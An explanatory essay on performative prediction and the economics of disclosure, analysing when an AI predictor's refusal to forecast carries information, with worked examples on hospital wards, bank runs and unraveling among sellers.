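# When an AI predictor declines to forecast: what its silence tells people and when silence is still right

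## How can a question have no correct forecast, and what does declining it mean?

A performative prediction is a forecast that changes the chance of the event it describes. Forecasts about people, unlike forecasts of eclipses, are often performative because people hear them and act. When a navigation service predicts light traffic on a road, drivers switch to that road and fill it. When a video site predicts that a visitor will like a clip, it displays the clip prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. Both examples come from *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of machine-learning work on the subject.

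An AI system that answers questions about the future for a large public routinely makes performative predictions. For some questions, any number it announced would change the outcome and so turn out wrong. The natural response is to decline, which means visibly not answering a question someone has asked. But people may act on the refusal too, so whether declining works depends on what they conclude from it.

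### Forecasts that survive their own announcement

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount a 1928 argument by Oskar Morgenstern, the economist who later founded game theory with John von Neumann. He argued that any economic forecast with enough authority and reach would set off economic activity that made the forecast wrong.

Let q be the forecaster's announced probability of an event, and let f(q) be the event's probability once people have heard q. The function f is called the *reaction function*. For an eclipse, f is constant because the announcement doesn't affect whether the eclipse happens. A *self-consistent forecast* is one that is still correct after people have reacted to it, so that f(q) = q. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, adopt self-consistency as their standard of honesty because people can't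 use q to plan if f(q) may be far from it.

Two papers refuted Morgenstern's claim in 1954. *The Predictability of Social Events*, by Grunberg and Modigliani, dealt with market prices, and a paper by Herbert Simon dealt with election polls. They showed that a self-consistent forecast always exists if f is continuous, meaning that f has no jumps. For a single probability, the proof uses the difference f(q) − q. At q = 0 it equals f(0), which cannot be negative, and at q = 1 it equals f(1) − 1, which cannot be positive. Because the difference is continuous, it must be zero for some q from 0 to 1, and at that point f(q) = q. Similarly, a line drawn from the left edge of a square to the right edge, without lifting the pencil or leaving the square, must touch the diagonal. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same result for events with more than two outcomes.

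The theorem guarantees at least one self-consistent forecast, and there may be several. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper's AI that forecasts a run on a bank. If the AI announces a probability q, the probability of a run becomes f(q) = q − 1.5(q − 0.1)(q − 0.6)(q − 0.9). Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-consistent, because announcing any of them would make a run exactly that likely. Announcing 30% would make the probability of a run about 25%.

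Grunberg and Modigliani's 1954 theorem establishes only that correct public prediction is possible if correct private prediction is. Their conclusion, reprinted in *Some Comments on the Problem of Self-Affecting Predictions* (Rochberg, 1967), says that continuity and bounds on the variables are together sufficient for this, but not necessary. They also thought that the world normally meets these conditions, but later writers disagree about this. In *Predictability and Reflexivity*, Grunberg (1986) still held that most self-defeating cases leave at least one correct forecast. Jordan (1980) had already found, in *On the predictability of economic events*, that even in otherwise well-behaved economies a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. In *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance*, Polakow, Gebbie and Flint (2023)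 report the view that continuous reactions are socially unrealistic, so the theorem rarely applies.

To compute a correct public forecast, a forecaster has to know the whole reaction function, including how far people will believe the announcement. Palacio-Vera (2023) therefore observes in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that such a forecast may exist without any forecaster ever getting to know it. *Forecasting with Feedback* (2023) adds that the early models treat the reaction function as fixed from outside the model. This leaves little room for an audience that wonders why the forecaster spoke or stayed silent.

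### A ward that no number fits

Suppose a hospital ward may overflow next weekend. If the announced risk q is at most 0.5, nobody changes plans, and the ward overflows with probability 0.8. If q is above 0.5, the managers postpone operations and call in extra nurses, and the probability drops to 0.2. The reaction function is then:

- f(q) = 0.8 when q ≤ 0.5
- f(q) = 0.2 when q > 0.5

No forecast q is correct. If the predictor announces a risk of 50% or less, the managers relax and the risk is 80%. If it announces more than 50%, they act and the risk is 20%. On the graph, f jumps across the diagonal, where the forecast would equal the risk, without touching it. The least inaccurate forecast is 50%, which is still off by 30 percentage points.

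Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, give a Covid version in which each policy's outcome is certain. Policy makers impose social distancing exactly when the forecast chance of many cases is above one half. Cases will be few if they impose it and many otherwise, so every forecast is wrong. This is sometimes called the prophet's dilemma.

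The jump in the ward example comes from a single group of managers with a single cut-off. Suppose instead that many departments each have their own cut-off, spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6, and that each one's precautions lower the risk slightly. The reaction function then falls almost linearly from 0.8 to 0.2 over that range and crosses the diagonal at 0.5. An announcement of 50% would now be correct, but fragile, since announcing 52% would lower the risk to 44%. The dispute over whether real reactions are continuous therefore probably has no general answer, because a crowd with varied cut-offs reacts smoothly while a single official with a written threshold can produce a jump.

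One way to say something about the ward without declining is to give a conditional forecast, such as an 80% chance of overflow if nobody changes plans and 20% if the managers act. Boeken and colleagues show that such forecasts avoid the dilemma when the announcement affects the outcome only through the action named in the condition, and nothing else influences both the action and the outcome. But a conditional forecast answers a different question, so a patient who asks whether the ward will overflow still doesn't get a number.

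Another is to randomise. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that a predictor which draws its forecasts partly at random can stay calibrated on average, however abruptly people react. For the ward, it could toss a fair coin each weekend to choose between announcing 50% and 50.1%. The managers would then act about half the time, and over many weekends the ward would overflow about half the time, as forecast. Yet the true risk on any given weekend would be either 80% or 20%, depending on whether the managers act. Perdomo shows that forecasts can pass very demanding tests of calibration and still explain none of the variation in outcomes, and the coin-tossing predictor is about that uninformative.

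### Three reasons for declining

A predictor may decline to forecast because it lacks the knowledge, because it should not share the forecast, or because any forecast would become false once given. People often confuse these reasons, which need different remedies.

A predictor may decline to forecast because it has too little evidence, in which case more evidence would help. In *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning*, O'Neill and Costello (2026) distinguish this familiar case from one that has had much less attention, in which the evidence is good enough to rule out every available answer. They imagine 100 people with identical records, exactly 50 of whom have some attribute, and a classifier that must give identical people the same yes or no. The classifier abstains because either label would be wrong for half the group, and the group is large enough for it to be confident of that. The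 ward's predictor is in a similar position, except that it may use any number between 0 and 1. The classifier could describe its group correctly if it were allowed to answer "50%", but no number is correct for the ward, and better knowledge of the managers would only strengthen the evidence for that.

Sometimes a predictor has a usable estimate but should withhold it because of what releasing it would do. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes an AI system that can do this. Its core only estimates probabilities, and a separate layer decides what to release. The system first estimates the probability of specified harms if it answers and if it abstains, then converts both to log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). If the log-odds of harm are higher for answering than for abstaining by more than a set threshold, the system outputs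 "noprediction" instead of the number. For example, if a harm has a 1% chance when the system abstains and a 3% chance when it answers, the difference is about 1.1 in natural logarithms, and the system withholds the number if the threshold is lower than that.

All of these refusals can look the same to the person who asked. Giving the same response in different situations is called *pooling*. A predictor with a single refusal message pools cases where the answer is unknown, dangerous or nonexistent, so the person has to guess which case applies.

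### Knowing what will happen and being able to say it

Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished public predictions from private ones, which change nothing because nobody hears them. In the ward example, suppose the managers treat silence as no news and leave their plans alone. The predictor can then privately predict, correctly and to any precision, that the ward will overflow with probability 0.8, but announcing this would make it false. A question has no correct forecast when every forecast would be made wrong by its announcement, even though the probability itself may not be uncertain. Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulty of social forecasting lies in private prediction, but when the reaction function has a jump, private prediction can be easy and public prediction impossible.

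The private figure does rest on an assumption about how people take silence. If the managers read a refusal as a bad sign and call in the extra nurses, the risk under silence is 0.2. The predictor has to forecast that reaction like any other. The same holds for the release rule that Bengio and colleagues propose, which compares the harm from answering with the harm from abstaining: if the refusal itself alarms people, abstaining is not a harmless baseline. (Whether silence can be a consistent answer in its own right is a question for a later section.)

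### How much a refusal gives away

What people can learn from a refusal depends on the *refusal rule*, the rule they know or guess the predictor uses to decide which questions to decline. A refusal is uninformative only if it is equally likely whatever the truth is. If the predictor declines more often when the answer is yes, a refusal is evidence for yes, even if the refusal message is bland.

Take a question about whether a certain bank is short of cash. Before asking, people put the chance at 10%. The predictor tries not to start bank runs, so it declines 95% of the time if the bank is short and 5% of the time if it is not. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the bank is short, given a refusal:

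(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.095 / 0.140 ≈ 0.68

Of 1,000 such banks, 100 would be short of cash, and the predictor would decline to discuss 95 of them. It would also decline to discuss 45 of the 900 sound banks, so 95 of its 140 refusals would concern a bank in trouble. A refusal therefore raises the probability that a bank is short of cash from 10% to about 68%, quite possibly enough to start the run that the refusal was meant to prevent. The fact that the predictor answers at all is also informative, because only 5 of the 860 banks it does discuss, or about 0.6%, are short of cash.

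The result depends on the ratio between the two rates of refusal, here 19 to 1, and not on how often the predictor declines overall. If it declined half the time in either case, a refusal would leave the probability at 10%. If it declined only 2% of the time for banks in trouble and 0.1% for sound ones, the ratio would be 20 to 1 and each refusal would be slightly stronger evidence of trouble than before, so declining rarely is not enough to stop refusals from signaling trouble. The calculation also assumes that people know the two rates, or guess them about right. In a more extreme version of this inference, known in the economics of disclosure as *unraveling*, everyone discloses except whoever has the worst news, and people come to take silence to mean the worst.

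People can draw the same inference from refusals that have nothing to do with secrecy. Suppose the ward behaves as described above on only one weekend in five, the bad weekends. On the other four, the risk is 10% if nobody changes plans, so the predictor can announce 10% and be right. It declines only when no number would stay true once announced, which happens only on bad weekends. Although that reason seems innocent, when the predictor declines, managers who understand the rule will go from thinking a bad weekend is 20% likely to being certain of one, and they will call in the nurses.

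## Why is silence read as bad news?

Since the late 1970s, economists have studied unraveling, the process by which people come to assume the worst from silence. They have mainly studied sellers who know how good their product is and can choose whether to tell buyers. Unraveling depends on sellers wanting buyers to think well of the product. A predictor may have no such motive, so the argument only partly applies to it.

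### Five grades

Suppose a product has a grade from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and only the seller knows it. The seller can show buyers a certificate with the true grade or say nothing, but cannot lie. Buyers pay a price equal to the grade they expect.

At first buyers treat a silent seller as average and pay 3. A seller with a 4 or a 5 earns more by showing the certificate. Once buyers realise this, they know that a silent seller has a 1, 2 or 3, and they pay only 2. A seller with a 3 now earns more by disclosing. That leaves grades 1 and 2, so buyers pay a silent seller 1.5, and a seller with a 2 discloses as well. Buyers then take silence to mean grade 1, so a seller with a 1 gets the same price either way.

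Buyers and sellers can work through all these steps in their heads before the first sale. The chain can't stop while the silent group still has two or more different grades, because the best grade is above the group's average and a seller who has it would earn more by disclosing. A finer scale adds few steps. With 100 equally likely grades, the chain takes seven steps instead of three.

Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, built a laboratory game on almost the same plan. A sender sees a number from 1 to 5 and either reveals it or stays silent, and a receiver guesses it. The sender earns more from higher guesses and the receiver from more accurate ones. In theory the game has one outcome, in which senders reveal every number above 1 and receivers answer silence with a guess of 1. (How real players behave is the subject of a later section.)

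### Who worked it out

The argument grew out of George Akerlof's 1970 paper on "lemons", or bad used cars. If buyers can't tell good cars from bad, they pay a price that reflects average quality, so owners of good cars keep them. Viscusi (1978), in *A Note on "Lemons" Markets with Quality Certification*, asked what happens if owners of above-average goods can get a certificate instead of leaving the market. Using examples from the labor market, Viscusi found that certification "unravels from the top down". Owners of the best goods certify first, which lowers the average quality of the uncertified goods and gives owners of the next best a reason to certify too.

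Hart and Grossman (1980), in *Disclosure Laws and Take-Over Bids*, applied the idea to legal duties to disclose, using the case of a bidder who must state why they are buying a company's shares. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, generalised their result. Disclosure is fairly easy to explain when sellers compete, because a good seller who stays silent loses business to good sellers who disclose. Grossman therefore studied the hardest case, a monopolist who will never meet the same customers again and has every incentive to mislead them.

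In Grossman's example, a seller has a box that holds between 0 and 100 apples and may make any true statement about the number, however vague. If the seller announces "at least six", buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have announced "at least seven". If the seller says nothing, they conclude that the box is empty. Buyers assume the worst quality consistent with what the seller has told them, so a vague statement hides a low number no better than silence does. By the same logic, if a hospital that wants to look safe announces that its risk of overflow is "at most 60%", people should assume the risk is 60%.

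Grossman's buyers can make the inference the first time they deal with a seller, because they work out from the seller's interests which statement each type of seller would choose. They don't have to check the claim before paying, as long as they can count the apples afterwards and hold the seller to a guarantee.

In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) gave a general definition of both kinds of news. One signal is more favorable than another if it leads to a higher estimate of quality whatever the buyer believed beforehand. A signal is neutral if it never changes anyone's beliefs, which means it must be equally likely whatever the quality. Milgrom then described a "persuasion game" in which a salesman has several pieces of data and may conceal any of them but may not misreport them.

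We can prove that this salesman reveals everything relevant. He could always disclose in full, so any other report he chooses must leave the buyer's estimate at least as high as full disclosure would. A buyer who understands the salesman's strategy is right on average, so any overestimates would have to be balanced by underestimates. Since the buyer never underestimates, the estimate always equals the one full disclosure would have produced.

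Milgrom's proof requires a buyer who responds sensibly to any report, including an unexpected one. This rules out the case where the buyer ignores every report and the salesman therefore never says anything useful. Milgrom calls the sensible buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism". The buyer is less skeptical in a variant of the game where he can take in only three facts out of ten. The salesman can report the best three, and the buyer assumes that each of the other seven is no better than the worst of those. Silence about a fact then puts an upper limit on how good it can be, without implying the worst.

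### What the argument needs

Unraveling depends on five conditions. The audience must know that the sender has the information. The sender must be able to prove it, and to do so without any burden. The audience must also know which way the sender wants to push the audience's beliefs, and must reason through every step.

Dye, in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, identifies a key assumption that buyers know when sellers are withholding something. Milgrom concedes that the persuasion game takes this assumption to an extreme, because the buyer can in effect verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know." If some sellers might have no certificate, silence has an innocent explanation, and buyers may mistake silent sellers with low grades for sellers without a certificate.

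Without proof, every seller would claim a 5, buyers would ignore the claim, and all five grades would sell for 3. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which nobody can check because "best" is too vague. Researchers disagree about certificates that are informative but fallible. De and Nabar argued in 1991 that such certificates prevent complete unraveling, while *Separating Equilibria with Imperfect Certification* finds that buyers can still tell all the grades apart once the model includes their decision whether to buy.

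If the certificate costs money, a seller whose grade is only slightly above the average for silent sellers won't buy one. Silence then means that the grade is too low to be worth certifying, which covers a range of grades. Grossman acknowledges that the theorem fails when disclosure is costly, so he urges "extreme caution" about concluding that disclosure laws are unnecessary. *False Modesty* (Harbaugh and To, 2017) even places Viscusi's original paper among the models in which messages are costly and mediocre news goes unreported.

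Buyers can work down from the top only because they know every seller wants to seem better. If some sellers wanted to seem worse, say to qualify for a subsidy, buyers couldn't tell whether a silent seller was hiding a high number or a low one. If buyers stop after the first step and keep paying 2 for silence, a seller with a 1 gains by hiding it and a seller with a 2 has no reason to disclose. Jin and colleagues found that laboratory players often trusted silence too much in roughly this way.

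Harbaugh and To point out that the early papers implicitly assume the audience has no information of its own. Suppose diners have heard a little about each restaurant, and better things about the better ones. A restaurant that only just earned its A grade then has the most to gain from displaying it, so displaying the grade can make a restaurant look anxious, and the best restaurants may prefer to rely on their reputation. They found a similar pattern among economists in one US state who hold doctorates. At universities that award doctorates, 6 of 128 used a title such as "Dr" in their voicemail greeting, against 33 of 121 elsewhere. Full disclosure is still a possible outcome in their model, but if the standard is easy enough to meet, there are also outcomes in which silence isn't read as bad news.

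### Silence from motive and silence by rule

A firm keeps quiet because it expects to gain by it, and its audience uses that motive to infer what it is hiding. A predictor with no stake in what people believe, such as the disinterested system that Bengio and colleagues propose, gains nothing by looking good. It doesn't speak up to distinguish itself from a silent group, as a firm would to get a better price, so the chain of inferences that drives unraveling doesn't start.

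A predictor's silence can be informative even to people who have no theory about its goals. Suppose it answers questions about hospital wards but withholds every risk above 70%. Anyone who knows this rule learns from a refusal that the risk is above 70%. If people previously thought every risk from 0% to 100% was equally likely, a refusal raises their estimate from 50% to 85%. The increase is larger when high risks are rare. If 95 wards in 100 have a risk of 10% and the other five have a risk of 80%, a refusal raises the estimate from the average of 13.5% to 80%.

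The 70% rule also shows how silence required by a rule differs from silence chosen to hide bad news. Assume, as before, that all risks are equally likely, but that the hospitals know their own risks, can prove them and want to look safe. If people read silence as 85%, a hospital with a risk of 75% will publish its figure. So will every other hospital below 85%, which raises the average among the silent ones to 92.5%, and so on until people read silence as 100%. The predictor's rule requires the same refusal at 75% as at 99%, so the average stays at 85%. People who mistake such a refusal for the silence of a firm with something to hide will therefore overreact.

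A rule for declining can also make silence reassuring. If a predictor declined whenever a risk was below 1%, because it couldn't estimate such small numbers well, a refusal would be good news. If it declined only when the probability was between 40% and 60%, a refusal would mean that the event was close to a coin toss. If it chose at random which questions to decline, a refusal would be neutral in Milgrom's sense.

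Grossman's buyers could infer quality from the seller's interests alone, but people who face a predictor without interests need to learn its rule for declining. The operator may publish the rule, or people can tally what happens after refusals. If someone collects 200 questions that the predictor declined and finds that the event happened in 170 of them, they can estimate the risk after the next refusal at about 85% without seeing the rule. That figure reflects whatever people do in response to a refusal, so it may not match the forecast the predictor withheld, but it may be more useful to someone deciding how to react.

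A rule is harder to separate from a motive when the people who write the rule have motives. A company may set the 70% cut-off to prevent panic or avoid blame, and users who don't know the cut-off can guess from this purpose that the predictor withholds alarming numbers. More seriously, the company may keep revising the rule. If it sees that people read a refusal as 85%, it might release all figures below 85% to spare those wards needless alarm. People would then read a refusal as 92.5%, which would give the company a reason to raise the cut-off again. The predictor's silence would unravel as the hospitals' did, even though the predictor itself had no motive.

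### Where a forecast differs from a box of apples

A buyer can count apples, but nobody can verify a forecast of 30% when it is made. A single outcome can't verify it later either, since a 30% risk is compatible with the ward overflowing or not. A forecaster who wanted to break away from a silent group could offer a good record over many questions, but that wouldn't prove this particular number. Verifiability, one of the conditions for unraveling, is therefore weak for forecasts even when the forecaster has a motive to disclose.

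Grossman suggests warranties as a partial substitute for verification when nobody can verify a product's quality but anyone can see it break down. A promise to pay $1,000 after a breakdown costs the seller $100 on average if the risk is 10% and $400 if it is 40%. Because the promise is cheaper for a seller with a reliable product, buyers should distrust a seller who offers less than full cover. A forecaster could likewise back a low estimate with a promise to pay if the event happens.

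This works less well for forecasts than it first appears. In Grossman's result, good and bad sellers all end up offering the same full warranty at the same price, so buyers are protected against a breakdown but never learn how likely it is. Except in some special cases, the result also assumes that buyers can't affect the chance of a breakdown. When a forecast is performative, its audience does affect the chance of the outcome. For example, ward managers who were fully compensated for an overflow would have less reason to call in extra nurses.

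Self-defeating questions differ from Grossman's setting in a more basic way. He stresses that his argument requires the seller to always be able to disclose the exact quality. On a bad weekend the ward's predictor can't give an accurate number, because announcing any number would make it false. Managers who hear a refusal therefore can't reason that the predictor could have told them the truth and chose not to, though they can still infer a bad weekend from the rule it follows.

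Finally, calling a forecast "bad news" requires knowing which outcome is bad, and for whom. This is clear for sellers, because they all prefer a higher price. But a forecast that interest rates will rise is bad for borrowers and good for savers, and a predictor without preferences favors neither. The wording of the question can also matter. Suppose a predictor withholds every probability above 70%. It will refuse to say whether a ward with an 80% risk will overflow, but if someone asks whether the ward will stay within capacity, it will answer 20%, which reveals the 80% risk.

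To close that gap, the predictor would also have to withhold every probability below 30%. If all risks are equally likely, a refusal then leaves the average estimate at 50%, but it reveals that the predictor's own estimate is well above or well below that. Under Milgrom's definitions, such a silence is not good, bad or neutral news. People who already have a hint about the answer can still draw a conclusion from it. For example, if the ward was nearly full on Thursday, a refusal on Friday makes an overflow look more likely.

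## When does silence not mean the worst?

Unraveling needs an audience that knows the sender has something to disclose, but a silent sender may not know the answer. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, offered this as a reason why managers can withhold even facts whose release wouldn't affect the firm's future earnings. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, extended the idea. Investors who hear nothing can't tell ignorance from bad news, so managers with bad news can hide among those who know nothing.

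### A seller who may not know

Suppose a product's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. With probability u the seller never learns the value. Otherwise the seller learns it and can prove it for free or say nothing. Buyers pay the value they expect, and a seller who doesn't know the value can't prove that they don't know it.

An informed seller discloses any value above the price that buyers pay for silence. Call that price t. The silent sellers then consist of a share u who don't know, with an average value of 1/2, and a share (1 − u)t who know that their value is below t, with an average of t/2. Buyers pay the average over the whole silent group, which must again equal t:

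t = [u × 1/2 + (1 − u)t × t/2] / [u + (1 − u)t]

Multiplying out gives (1 − u)t² + 2ut − u = 0, and the positive solution is:

t = √u / (1 + √u)

So t is both the value below which informed sellers stay quiet and the value buyers place on a silent seller's product. Golding (1982), working at the US Federal Trade Commission, had already found the same formula in *Disclosure of Product Quality Under Imperfect Information*, for firms whose product tests are sometimes inconclusive.

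If u is 0.25, 25 sellers in 100 don't know their product's value and so stay silent. Of the 75 who do know, the 25 whose products are worth less than 1/3 also stay silent. Products in the first group are worth 1/2 on average and those in the second 1/6, so buyers pay 1/3 when a seller is silent. In general, a share √u of all sellers stays silent, and a share 1 − √u of those know their product's value and are hiding it.

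| Chance that the seller doesn't know (u) | Value of silence (t) | Sellers who stay silent | Silent sellers who are hiding a low value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.81 | 0.47 | 90% | 10% |
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.04 | 0.17 | 20% | 80% |

Even a small share of uninformed sellers has a disproportionate effect because of the square root. If only one seller in 100 is uninformed, silence is worth 0.09 instead of 0, and one seller in ten stays quiet.

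Smith proves in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* that any continuous distribution of values over a finite range gives exactly one such cut-off. The cut-off rises with u but always lies below the overall average. Silence is therefore always somewhat bad news in this model, however common ignorance is, because some silent sellers are hiding low values and none are hiding high ones.

### Better predictors, more telling refusals

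A refusal from a predictor with no stake in the answer also reveals less if the predictor sometimes declines because it doesn't know. In the earlier ward example, the predictor declined only on bad weekends, which are one in five, so a refusal revealed that the weekend would be bad.

That example assumed the predictor always had the data it needed. Suppose instead that the data are missing on the same share u of good and bad weekends, and that the predictor also declines then. After a refusal, the chance of a bad weekend is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8u), which is 24% if u is 0.81, 50% if u is 0.25 and 86% if u is 0.04.

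The difference can change what the managers do. If nobody changes plans, the ward has an 80% chance of overflowing on bad weekends and a 10% chance on the others, so the risk after a refusal is about 27%, 45% or 70% in the three cases. Managers who call in extra nurses when the risk exceeds 50% will ignore refusals from the two less informed predictors and act on those from the best informed one. They start acting on refusals once u falls below about 19%. A hospital that repaired an unreliable data feed could therefore lead managers to call in nurses after refusals they would previously have ignored, even if the refusal rule stayed the same.

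How people interpret a predictor's silence depends on how much they think it knows. If it has a reputation for knowing almost everything, they will read its refusals harshly, even on questions where it has no information. Golding argues that markets correct such mistakes, because buyers can count how many products carry no quality claim. In the example with values from 0 to 1, buyers could square the share of silent sellers to get u, the share who don't know, so if 20% are silent, 4% don't know. Users can also count a predictor's refusals, but they would have to do so topic by topic, since a system that knows a lot about next weekend's hospital beds may know nothing about an election ten years away.

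Some audiences can check for themselves whether a silent sender has information. *Disclosing to Informed Traders* (Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith, 2023) studies investors who have private information about a firm whose manager may or may not be informed. Investors with more precise information are better at detecting an informed manager who is keeping quiet, which gives the manager more reason to disclose bad news. Similarly, a ward manager who saw the bed counts sent out that morning won't believe that the predictor declined to forecast because data were missing.

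It's also debatable whether a predictor can be ignorant in the sense the model requires. Smith doubts that the model suits companies' earnings forecasts, since a firm must have some worthwhile information about its own earnings. The doubt is at least as strong for a predictor that can fall back on a base rate. When the ward's data are missing, it can still work out that the risk averages 24% over all weekends if nobody changes plans. If it announced that figure whenever data were missing, every remaining refusal would again point to a bad weekend.

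### Proving ignorance

A seller can prove that they know a product's quality by showing a certificate, but they have no way to prove that they don't know it. Golding notes that a firm that exaggerates its product's quality will usually get caught, while a firm that falsely labels it "quality unknown" rarely will, because it can always claim that it never ran the test. A predictor can likewise show that it knows a subject by building up a good record of forecasts, but it can't prove ignorance by outputting "I don't know", because a system withholding an estimate could output the same words.

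Suppose an outside inspector could read the system's logs and certify that no ward data had arrived. After a certified refusal, people would still put the chance of a bad weekend at 20%, as if nobody had asked. If the refusal were uncertified, they would be certain that a bad weekend was coming. Certification would therefore let people tell when the predictor was declining for some reason other than ignorance, which gives an operator who wants refusals to go unnoticed a reason not to make ignorance provable.

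*Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) shows that, in theory, wasteful spending can replace the inspector. Suppose uninformed sellers visibly spend 0.5, the average value of the product, on something useless. If buyers conclude that these sellers are uninformed and pay 0.5, the sellers end up with nothing, which is no worse than what they'd get by staying silent when buyers assume the worst. A seller who knows that the value is 0.3 won't copy them, because disclosing earns 0.3 and copying earns nothing. Everyone's information comes out, but the uninformed sellers lose the whole value of their product. Bertomeu and colleagues question whether sellers would settle on something so expensive, and the result has little bearing on a predictor, which has no money to spend and isn't trying to get a good price.

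A sender who can't prove ignorance can acquire the information instead. In Golding's model, firms choose whether to pay for a test. If no firm tests, silence is worth 1/2, and a test gains a firm only 1/8 on average. If all firms test, silence is worth 0, and a firm that gave up testing would lose 1/2. When a test costs between 1/8 and 1/2, the market can settle with either all firms testing or none. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, likewise concludes that voluntary disclosure gives people too much incentive to acquire information. Companies that sell AI predictors could face the same pressure. If rival systems all answer questions about hospital beds, a system that declines them looks deficient, and its maker may buy the data even if the forecasts help no one.

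### When an answer has a price

A sender known to be informed may still stay quiet because disclosure is costly. The cost may be an auditor's fee or the damage done when competitors learn a secret. Verrecchia's 1983 model, which followed one by Jovanovic, is the standard treatment. As Smith sets it out, a seller discloses only if the value minus the cost c is at least the price buyers pay a silent seller. Suppose values are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and sellers below a cut-off T stay quiet. Buyers then pay silent sellers their average value, T/2. A seller at the cut-off does equally well either way, so T − c = T/2, which makes the cut-off 2c and the price for silent sellers c. At a cost of 0.1, sellers with values below 0.2 stay quiet and get 0.1. At a cost of 0.5 or more, nobody discloses.

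Bertomeu and colleagues show that a cost of disclosure doesn't always stop unraveling, though textbook accounts often assume it does. Full disclosure remains possible as long as the cost never exceeds the value that the seller is proving. Suppose proof costs 10% of the value. If buyers paid silent sellers 0.45, everyone with a value of 0.5 or more would disclose, since 90% of 0.5 is 0.45. The remaining silent sellers would average only 0.25, so the price would fall and more sellers would disclose, until all of them had. A fixed fee stops this process because it exceeds the value that the worst sellers could prove.

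They also treat ignorance as a special case of cost, since a seller who doesn't know the value faces, in effect, an infinite cost of proving it. Other sellers have moderate costs that buyers can't see. Some of them disclose mediocre values because their costs are lower, and others hide good values because their costs are higher, so silence becomes a weaker sign of low value.

An AI predictor can give a forecast with almost no effort, so the drawback that matters is the harm an answer might do. The release rule that Bengio and colleagues propose is based on that harm. A firm weighs the cost of disclosure against the higher price that good news would bring, so it discloses very good news and withholds bad news. A disinterested predictor gains nothing from good news, so it declines whenever the harm passes the threshold, however good the news is. How much its refusal reveals depends on whether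 the harm varies with the answer. If someone asks whether a certain attack on a bank's computers would succeed, either answer helps the attacker, so a refusal reveals little about which is true. If someone asks whether the bank is short of cash, only "yes" would start a run, so a refusal suggests that the answer is "yes".

*Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) studies a variation in which each sender has an exact observation of something that keeps changing, but the audience doesn't know how old the observation is. If certifying its age costs anything at all, senders with fresh observations certify them and those with stale ones stay quiet. When the changing quantity tends to drift back towards its average, the difference between observations one and two days old matters much more than the difference between 30 and 31 days, so at some age certifying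 is no longer worth the cost.

The same reasoning applies to a predictor that declines when its data are too old, although it declines by rule and not to save a fee. Its refusal shows only that the data are old, as long as their age is unrelated to how full the ward is. But if overworked nurses stop entering bed counts when the ward is crowded, a refusal is also a sign of crowding.

### Audiences with unknown tastes

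Sellers all want to look good, but some senders don't know what looks good to their audience. A politician deciding whether to publish tax returns may not know whether voters would admire a high income or prefer a low one that justifies a small tax bill. Philip Bond and Yao Zeng explain in *Silence is Safest*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, how such doubt can stop unraveling if the sender also dislikes risk. A sender who cares only about the average reaction can still rank the possible disclosures, so unraveling starts from the best one as usual.

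Suppose the sender's number is between −1 and 1, and half the possible audiences like high numbers while the other half like low ones. A sender who discloses 0.9 gets a payoff of 0.9 from one kind of audience and −0.9 from the other. If senders at both extremes stay silent, the audience can tell from silence that the number is extreme, but not whether it is good or bad. It averages the two possibilities, so a silent sender gets about 0 from either kind of audience. Senders with numbers near 0 risk little with either audience, so they disclose.

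Bond and Zeng cite evidence that top business schools are the least likely to advertise their rankings and mid-ranked schools the most likely. This only partly fits their prediction, because it concerns silence at the top, which other theories also explain.

A predictor without preferences gains nothing by withholding a forecast, so the argument doesn't apply to it directly, but it may well apply to the company that runs the predictor. A company that serves supporters of both parties might let its system give election forecasts near 50% but decline to give lopsided ones, because those would anger one side. A refusal would then indicate that the race had a clear favorite, and anyone who had seen a few polls could tell who it was.

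### Leaving it to others to say

A strong sender may stay quiet because someone else will soon supply the good news. *Inside and outside information* (Quigley and Walther, 2017) studies banks in a crisis whose investors will withdraw their money unless they see reason not to. Each bank can prove how sound it is at a small cost, and must decide whether to do so before a regulator publishes stress test results.

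Without the test, every bank that is sound enough proves it, and investors run on the rest. With an informative test, the soundest banks expect a good result, so they stay silent and save the cost of proving their soundness themselves. Investors then think better of silent banks, because the group includes some excellent ones. This makes silence attractive to the next soundest banks, whose silence raises investors' opinion of the group further, and so on. Quigley and Walther call this reverse unraveling. A slightly more accurate test can sharply reduce what banks disclose. In a crisis this may be welcome, because the silence of strong banks protects weak ones from a run.

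Silence before an announcement is easier to excuse than silence after one. If banks could wait for the test result and still prove their soundness in time, the strongest banks would have more reason to speak up after a poor result.

A similar result holds in Harbaugh and To's model, even though disclosure costs nothing. Suppose sellers' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a seller whose quality is above 0.4 can show a pass certificate. Each buyer has also heard either good or bad news about the seller, and the probability that the news is good equals the seller's quality. If nobody shows certificates, a seller of quality q can expect buyers to estimate the quality at 1/3 + q/3 on average. That is about 0.47 for a seller who only just passed and about 0.63 for a seller of quality 0.9. If buyers assume that anyone who shows a certificate only just passed, showing it would lower their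 estimate to 0.4. So no seller shows the certificate, and buyers don't think worse of a seller for staying quiet.

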